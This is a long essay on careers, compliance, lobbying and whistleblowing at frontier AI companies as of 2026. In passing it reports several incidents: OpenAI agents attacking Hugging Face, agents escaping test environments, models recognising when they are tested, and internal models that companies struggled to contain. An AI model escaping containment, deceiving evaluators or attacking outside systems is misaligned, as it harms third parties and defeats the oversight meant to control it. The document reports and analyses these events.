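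Some other duties produce documents that the public never sees. Roughly every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

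Deciding what counts as an incident can be hard. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack would then count as an incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about each of these conditions.

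### Whether the law gives staff more power

A legal duty gives an employee a stronger argument in a meeting. The product managers Ali studied could tell ethics staff that they had no time. That is harder to say to someone who can point to a commitment the company has published and must keep. METR's guide to frontier AI rules describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding under SB 53. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

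The fine by itself is a weak reason to keep the promise. Suppose that a week's delay would cost a company $20 million and that it sees a one in ten chance of paying the maximum penalty for a single violation:

0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

A manager who cared only about money would release the model on time. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the same calculation gives

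0.1 × 3% × $30 billion = $90 million

and the delay becomes the cheaper choice. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so this exaggerates the difference, but a compliance officer who can cite the EU rules probably has more influence than one who can cite only California's. The California State Assembly, in an analysis of SB 53, describes the law as taking a "very light-touch approach". The analysis also records that the maximum penalty had come down from $10 million.

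Older laws can add to the pressure. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on these claims, but they help anyone inside an AI company who wants to delete a reassuring sentence that the evidence does not support.

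The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes most of the standards it must meet. A specific promise is easy to break, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra safeguards against a model at that level acting deceptively or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, that the wording was "ambiguous" and that its own safety report for the model clarified it (Fortune, 2026).

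### Evidence from older compliance jobs

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a survey of 346 organisations to examine how US employers responded to civil rights law. The laws defined discrimination vaguely, emphasised procedures over results and were weakly enforced. Employers created equal opportunity offices and written rules, which showed that they were paying attention to the law but did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Edelman called these structures symbolic but did not think they were always empty.

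*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly accepted employers' policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fairness without asking whether they worked. If the same happened with SB 53, a judge might accept a long framework and tidy test results, which compliance staff had helped to produce, as proof of care even if the tests were poor.

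Other research on the same laws is more encouraging. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 US workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management. Making a dedicated manager or a committee responsible for progress did much more, and some programmes worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules. A compliance job that carries responsibility for a clear goal therefore seems more likely to change something than one that mostly involves organising training.

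Banks have employed compliance officers for decades, under laws with far larger penalties than SB 53. In *Between the Hammer and the Anvil?* (2009), the criminologist Antoinette Verhage described Belgian officers who had to look for money laundering on the state's behalf while working for banks that wanted to keep their customers. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts showed with an economic model that high fines for missing a suspicious transaction lead banks to report almost everything, which makes the useful reports hard for regulators to find. An AI company afraid of SB 53 could similarly publish a 300-page report in which readers miss the one alarming result.

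A strict law doesn't guarantee that a company will pay for compliance work either. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to money laundering offences in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said executives had held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. The bank had compliance officers throughout, but for six years it did not monitor about 92% of its transactions by value.

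A compliance team may have more influence if its head is senior. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Risk officers do different work from compliance officers, and banks that were already cautious may have chosen to pay their risk officers well. Still, the finding gives candidates a reason to ask how senior the head of compliance is.

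None of this research concerns AI companies, and SB 53 is less than a year old. Legal duties probably help staff who want a company to keep a safety promise, provided that the promise is specific and somebody senior is responsible for it. Staff who doubt that a product should exist gain much less, because once a model has passed the required tests, a manager can reply that it complies. SB 53 also does little for someone whose main concern is biased lending or the treatment of workers, because those harms rarely fit its definition of catastrophe. Discrimination or privacy law would be more useful to them.

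### What policy teams do

Compliance staff apply existing rules, while policy staff try to influence future ones. In its job advertisement *External Affairs, US Federal*, Anthropic seeks someone to run advocacy campaigns and build relationships with Democrats in the House of Representatives. Another policy role at Anthropic involves getting internal experts to agree on the company's position and refining its wording. The second role may give someone with ethical concerns more influence, because the company has not yet settled its position when the work begins.

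Policy staff may also believe that they serve the public, and sometimes they do, but the company decides what they ask for. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company would keep arguing for export controls on advanced chips, model transparency and a clear federal framework for AI (*Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, 2026). Export controls could slow dangerous uses of AI abroad, and they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. An outsider can't tell which reason mattered more to the company, and the staff member making the case may not know either.

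These teams are growing, though current headcounts don't seem to be public. Axios reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was tripling its policy team and opening a permanent Washington office. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's global affairs team had grown from three people to 35 in about 18 months, with a target of 50 by the end of that year.

Lobbying spending is easier to follow because companies must disclose it every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first three months of 2026. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) put their second-quarter spending at $1.97 million and $1.2 million. Meta spent $5.99 million in the same quarter. Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than the $3.1 million it spent in all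 of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. POGO may count payments that the other figures leave out, so its total shouldn't be compared with the earlier ones.

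Federal disclosures also exclude campaign money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, about thirty times what Anthropic and OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic funded opposition to the group. Anthropic has also set up a political action committee funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

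### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's disclosed lobbying subjects in the second quarter included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Its public letters describe its positions in more detail. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government, and to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. That August, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as meeting the state's requirements if they had joined federal or European safety arrangements.

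SB 53 as enacted has a narrower provision, which lets a company follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's only if the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's letter influenced this provision.

Safety advocates also objected to how OpenAI treated its critics. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding, among other things, his private messages with California legislators. Encode had supported SB 53, and Calvin accused the company of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group. The dispute would have made the job difficult for a policy employee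 who had joined OpenAI to work with groups like Encode.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Citing three people with knowledge of the effort, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly pitching the draft to Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

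Calvin and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected most sharply, with Calvin saying the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics over the weekend. The table draws on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Cimino at length.

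| Subject | What the draft proposed | Objection | Cimino's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking would do | The court need not weigh the harm of leaving the model available (Calvin) | The power needs a guard against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
| Size of the danger | Over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law, and it is probably time to look at it again |
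| Outside evaluators | They would register with the government but need no licence | They would compete to offer the cheapest and easiest audit (Bullock) | States should keep a role in setting standards for them |
| State laws | Federal law would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States and their courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk | The company would rewrite this part, which was "not precise enough" |

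The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws, but it would assign the assessments to licensed organisations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Hashim still thought Anthropic's draft was better in some respects, such as its security requirements for companies.

The biggest dispute was whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Calvin thought it probably would. Cimino pointed out that the government would keep its strong national security powers and export controls. In June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take models offline. That episode also gave the company a selfish reason to want a court to check the government's power over it. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse a power to block models, but argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, since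 some AI accidents might be irreversible.

Dario Amodei gave his own account in a December post, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders say sensible things about safety laws and must now be judged by what they do. The fullest report of it, in Chinese, is 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas in legal language, that the result was not even a first draft of a full bill, and that he had never read it. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text was packaged to look complete, and its section on state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he thought the team had gone beyond its intended task.

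Amodei contrasted this with SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He said he had written several alternative designs for it, drafted most of the company's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. He added that Anthropic later pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in several other states and played a key part in passing one in Illinois. His post also drew the opposite criticism from people who asked why the head of a private company was designing laws at all.

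Both of Amodei's descriptions of the draft can be true, and the criticism is still persuasive. Lawmakers tend to start from whatever text they have, so even an informal draft can set the limits of a negotiation. The episode also shows how much freedom policy staff can have. A few people drafted rules for the whole industry without their chief executive reading them, and a careless clause about state laws damaged Anthropic's reputation among safety advocates more than its essays could easily repair.

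### Moving between companies, government and advocacy

People often move between company policy teams, governments and campaign groups. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before leading Anthropic's national security policy work. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, also went to Anthropic, though not to lobby. In the other direction, Jade Leung left OpenAI's governance team for the UK's AI Safety Institute and became its chief technology officer. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. An AVERI staff member was among the critics of Anthropic's draft.

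A company that hires from government gains contacts as well as expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), found that US lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Their skills had presumably not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access. A company is likely to value a former official's contacts too, and to value them less after an election.

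By hiring from AI companies, government gains people who know how those companies build and test models, which it can rarely teach its own staff. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015), a study of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found some evidence against the common fear that officials will go easy on a future employer. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases harder, perhaps to show off their ability, although the pattern was less reassuring in Washington. The finding may not apply to AI specialists, who may have only three possible employers, far fewer than lawyers have.

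A company background can also end a government career, as it did for Collin Burns, who lost his post after four days. Former insiders bring advocacy groups credibility and knowledge of how companies make decisions, but companies can pay their best people several times as much as these groups can. Campaigners who hope to be hired by a company may also soften their criticism.

### What to establish before accepting

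An applicant for a compliance job could pick one sentence about test results from the company's latest system card and ask who supplied the result, who approved the wording, and whether anyone wanted it to read differently. The answers will show whether compliance staff see the raw evidence or only a summary from the team that wants to launch. As with an ethics team, the applicant could also ask who the head of compliance reports to and when compliance last delayed a release. An applicant whose name would go on a filing should find out whether they can refuse to approve it. SB 53 fines the company rather than the employee, but some other laws can penalize individuals. In 2017 the former compliance chief of the money transfer firm MoneyGram paid $250,000 to settle a case that the US government had brought against him personally.

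An applicant for a policy job can learn more from the company's record than from its public essays. US lobbying disclosures are free to read online and list the subjects and bills that a company lobbied on. The applicant can compare them with what the company says it cares about, then ask the hiring manager for an example of a law the company supported that would have cost it money. The applicant should also ask what happens when an employee disagrees with a company position. For example, an employee who preferred the FRONTIER Act might have spent October 2026 defending a weaker draft to friends who had worked on the stronger one.

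Anyone who hopes to enter or return to government should check how soon they could sell their shares. US law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their financial interests, so a new official who still held a large stake in Anthropic might have to stay out of the decisions they were hired to make.

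## Raising a concern or resigning

An employee who thinks a frontier AI company is doing something dangerous can object or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice", and argued that each affects the other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave. But if leaving is very easy, people may go without trying to change anything, and those who care most are often the first to go.

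Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers oppose the release of a model, and managers will delay it if at least 15 object. If 8 of the 20 have already resigned, the remaining 12 are too few to delay it. The company also looks more united, since only 13% of its remaining researchers oppose the release, down from 20%.

Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people stay and push for change. He argued that when an organisation can harm everyone, people who leave still suffer from what it does, and the worse the danger gets, the stronger the case seems for staying to prevent something even worse. He was thinking partly of US officials who kept their posts during the Vietnam War. A researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone is in much the same position.

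Many AI researchers can leave fairly easily because rival companies want to hire them and California largely refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Moving to a rival can take longer in Britain, where Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements, lasting up to a year, for some staff. Unvested shares also make leaving expensive, especially just before a large block of them is due to vest.

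The most effective threat to quit at a frontier AI company had little to do with safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees acted together and had another employer to go to. They also had a financial reason to want him back, because his dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares at risk. No group of similar size appears to have threatened to leave over a dangerous model.

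### How often employees keep quiet

In an October survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% named fear of blacklisting in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity.

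A reader would need to know how many people answered, who employed them and how the agency found them before relying on these percentages. If the agency used an open invitation, people with a grievance would have been more likely to respond. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked at a frontier AI company.

The question was broad as well. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so somebody who let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy would count alongside somebody who hid evidence of a dangerous model. It also asked whether this had ever happened. If a person keeps quiet in one meeting out of every hundred, the chance that they have done so at least once after 171 meetings is

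1 − 0.99¹⁷¹ ≈ 82%

and the chance that they have done so more than once is about 51%, close to the survey's 54%. The results could therefore describe people who usually speak up.

If the agency asked only the 82% who stayed silent for their reasons, those who feared blacklisting make up about 34% of everyone surveyed. Such fear can keep people quiet even if it is mistaken, but it isn't evidence that companies blacklist anyone.

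In a larger survey by WRITER, which sells AI software to businesses, three in ten employees felt it was unsafe to tell their employer when AI acted harmfully or unethically, according to HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation*. This appears to be WRITER's survey of 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the US and Europe, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. The employees used AI at work but mostly did not build it, and they had fewer shares at stake than staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

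People who build AI have voiced similar worries in interviews. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. Interviews can show what worries people but not how common the worry is, and no survey with a random sample of frontier AI company staff seems to be public.

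### Objecting together

A shared statement spreads the risk that otherwise falls on whoever notices a problem, as Ali's participants described. In July 2026, staff from several AI companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause, but 72% of Movchan survey respondents said they would support one. The two groups may hold different views, or people may ask for less when they sign their names.

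Employees at Meta made a more specific demand. In April 2026 the company installed software that recorded their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes how more than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional. Meta had scaled it back by June, even though it was then cutting about a tenth of its workforce.

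The economists Gans and Landry model what happens when a company needs its workers to train the system that will replace them. These workers can withhold what they know while still doing their jobs, for example by leaving unusual cases unlabelled. This gave Meta's staff some power beyond the petition. Researchers who object to a release have less of this power once they have finished training the model. US labour law also generally protects non-supervisory employees who act together over their own working conditions. A protest about keystroke monitoring fits that protection much better than one about human extinction.

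### Contract terms that restrict speech

Almost every AI company has employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which stops them from revealing secrets such as training methods. A non-disparagement agreement also bans criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. A former employee who signed only a confidentiality agreement could write that the company is reckless, as long as they left out confidential details.

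In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the term. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from non-disparagement agreements unless those agreements bound both sides. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had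 also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because these laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

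- not to ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. Someone who is wrong about the danger could reveal a security weakness or a valuable training method. But without such a promise, a company can ignore every internal complaint and punish anyone who takes one elsewhere.

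Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind and was still leading a research team there a year later.

### Legal protection in December 2026

California's SB 53 now covers some of the gap that the letter described by protecting employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They qualify only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

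A pretraining researcher, who trains a model before others make it safe, probably falls outside this group, as does an ethicist who studies biased lending. But older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a superior. Since SB 53 requires large companies to follow their own published frameworks, the older law may protect a researcher outside the safety team who reports that the company broke a safety promise in its framework.

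Anthropic's employees gained a federal protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Such fraud might include telling investors that safeguards work when tests show otherwise.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report, and to whom | Job applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
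| SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | No |
| California Labor Code | Any employee | A suspected breach of the law, to a public authority or someone in the company with power over the problem | Probably, if a new employer rejects them for an earlier report |
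| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders, to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Yes, under Labor Department rules |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Current and former staff, and contractors | Suspected breaches of the AI Act, within the company or to an authority | Yes, for breaches they learn about while applying |
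| UK whistleblowing law | Workers | Lawbreaking or danger to anyone's health or safety, to the employer or a suitable authority | Only in the National Health Service |

The European directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It explicitly forbids industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation, and it can protect someone who goes public, for instance when the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

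In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers across the United States who report serious dangers to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

None of these laws broadly protects applicants whom a company rejects because they worry about AI. California also limits employers' ability to penalise political activity, and this protection might cover campaigning for a law to pause AI. However, the applicant would have to prove why the company rejected them.

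### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

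He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. He also said that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. It troubled him too that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

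So Coxon was mainly making a forecast. He released no documents and accused Anthropic of no particular violation. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) compares him with Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 and gave journalists and officials thousands of internal pages. But outsiders could check Haugen's claims against the documents, while they could test Coxon's mainly by asking his colleagues.

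Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He said that shares there begin to vest after six, so he gave up his entire grant, though the number of shares isn't public. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which gave him some financial interest in a rival. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and the temporary ban he suggested on improving models would probably have lowered the value of those shares too.

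His colleagues' replies were unusually frank. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models behave as intended) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The estimate is his personal judgement, but he published it while still working at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the situation required extreme caution.

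On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed mostly about the danger. In an essay the day before, Amodei had written that companies should pace their work, which he said did not mean halting training, but Coxon had argued that stopping might be necessary.

By the blogger paddo's count, the first post had 169 million views by then, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Paddo attributes the larger audience to the colleagues who confirmed the post. That is plausible, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts had already reached more than 100 million people overnight. They also came soon after both companies had admitted that their models had escaped from test environments.

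Sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that AI policy accounts shared the post almost immediately. This shows that he planned the announcement, as someone who wants to send a message by leaving might well do. The planning has little bearing on whether he was right, and his colleagues' replies make his sincerity less important.

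Politicians reacted quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat calling for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, said he would introduce one soon. In October the speaker of New York's city council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, asked Coxon to testify alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). The council was considering several bills on AI safeguards.

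It is harder to see what his resignation changed at Anthropic. The company kept building models and listed its shares ten weeks later. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but staff and companies had been discussing "pacing" since the summer. Coxon could no longer argue against the next release from inside the company, though four months into the job he may have had little influence to lose.

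Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so his career won't show whether frontier AI companies would hire him again.

### What earlier objectors did next

Six better-known people give some idea of what can happen after a public dispute with a technology company.

| Person | Dispute | Later work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Poulson | Resigned from Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China | Founded Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that investigates technology companies' links with governments |
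| Meredith Whittaker | Helped organise a staff walkout at Google and opposed its military AI work, then left in 2019 | Advised the US Federal Trade Commission, then became president of Signal, which runs a private messaging app |
| Timnit Gebru | Left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Lost her job at Google in 2021 | Joined Hugging Face |
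| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI |
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its priorities | Joined Anthropic within weeks |

All six found or created work related to technology, so a public objection doesn't necessarily end a career. But only Leike went to another frontier AI company. He had led one of the best-known safety teams, and Anthropic could present his arrival as a sign that it took safety seriously. The other five may not have wanted such a job, or may have known they wouldn't get one.

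Famous objectors are a poor sample for judging the risk of blacklisting, because publicity attracts donors, speaking invitations and sympathetic employers. An unknown engineer who raised a concern and then received a lukewarm reference gets none of these, and is unlikely to make the news if recruiters stop replying. The sample is also small. If blacklisting ended the careers of 30% of objectors, a random group of six would still include no such case about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

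A more informative study would take everyone who left the safety and ethics teams of several companies in one year, and compare the later jobs of people who had objected with the jobs of similar colleagues who had not. Researchers would need confidential interviews to identify people who had objected only internally. No such study appears to exist. The best experimental evidence is still the study in which accounting professionals judged a former whistleblower.

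### Concerns inside the companies in November 2026

Two months after Coxon left, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Axios described systems much more powerful than the public ones and reported that both companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether the companies should use future models only internally.

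OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't in itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or a few thousand, so the report doesn't establish what most staff think, though it suggests that Coxon's fears were not unusual.

If companies keep more models internal, outsiders will depend more on employees for information. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a company releases a model, so a model that stays internal may never have one. The company also writes the summaries of internal risks that it sends to the state. An employee who knows a summary is misleading may be the only person able to correct it.

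### The steps open to an employee

Most employees first raise a concern with a manager, and many problems should be resolved there. The steps below are in order of increasing risk, but someone who has discovered an immediate danger may need to skip several.

| Step | What it can achieve | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the colleagues responsible | Corrects a misunderstanding or an honest mistake | Little, beyond some embarrassment |
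| Put the concern to a manager in writing | Creates a record and makes somebody answer | A reputation for being difficult, or a worse performance review |
| Use the formal internal channel | Reaches people outside the team, sometimes anonymously | In a small team, the details may reveal who complained |
| Object with colleagues | Shows that the concern is widely shared | Managers may single out the organisers |
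| Report to a regulator | Can start an investigation with legal powers | Retaliation, and a long dispute if the law doesn't cover the report |
| Resign quietly | Ends the employee's own part in the work | Lost shares, and the company may learn nothing |
| Resign and criticise the company publicly | Reaches voters and politicians | A legal threat, or employers who avoid known critics |
| Give confidential material to the press | Lets outsiders check the claim | Dismissal, a lawsuit and possibly prosecution |

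An employee should talk to an independent lawyer before going to a regulator, and preferably before using the formal channel. They should keep dated notes of what they said and how managers responded, but should not send company files to a personal account, because breaking a rule about documents makes a dismissal easier to defend. Whatever their real motives were, Google and OpenAI both cited mishandling of confidential information when they dismissed ethics and safety researchers.

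SB 53 lets an employee it covers go to the state attorney general without first using the company's internal channel, and the European directive also allows people to report directly to an authority. This matters if the person running the internal channel is involved in the problem.

Someone who plans both to report a danger and to resign will usually do better to report first. While still employed, they can ask further questions and see whether the company fixes the problem. Once they leave, they lose access to the evidence, and managers can tell investigators that the former employee's information is out of date. They should also have a lawyer read any exit agreement before signing it, especially if it offers money in return for silence.

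An applicant can find out some of this before joining. In 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and they can ask any other company for its equivalent. They can also ask to see the standard exit agreement and ask whether anything in it could affect vested shares.

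## Choosing between a company job and outside oversight

People with the same fears about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says it thinks such a job is the best option for some of its readers, but that other jobs at the same companies may be extremely harmful. It based the advice on three surveys of people it considers experts and last rewrote it substantially in August 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face or Anthropic sold shares to the public. The advice concerns catastrophic risk, so it is less useful to someone mainly worried about biased lending.

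### Reasons to join and the objections to them

The most practical reason to take a company job is access. A safety researcher inside a frontier AI company can study models before release, use far more computing power than most universities have, and ask the people who trained a model how they did it. Someone designing a company's safety rules can also talk to the staff who must follow them.

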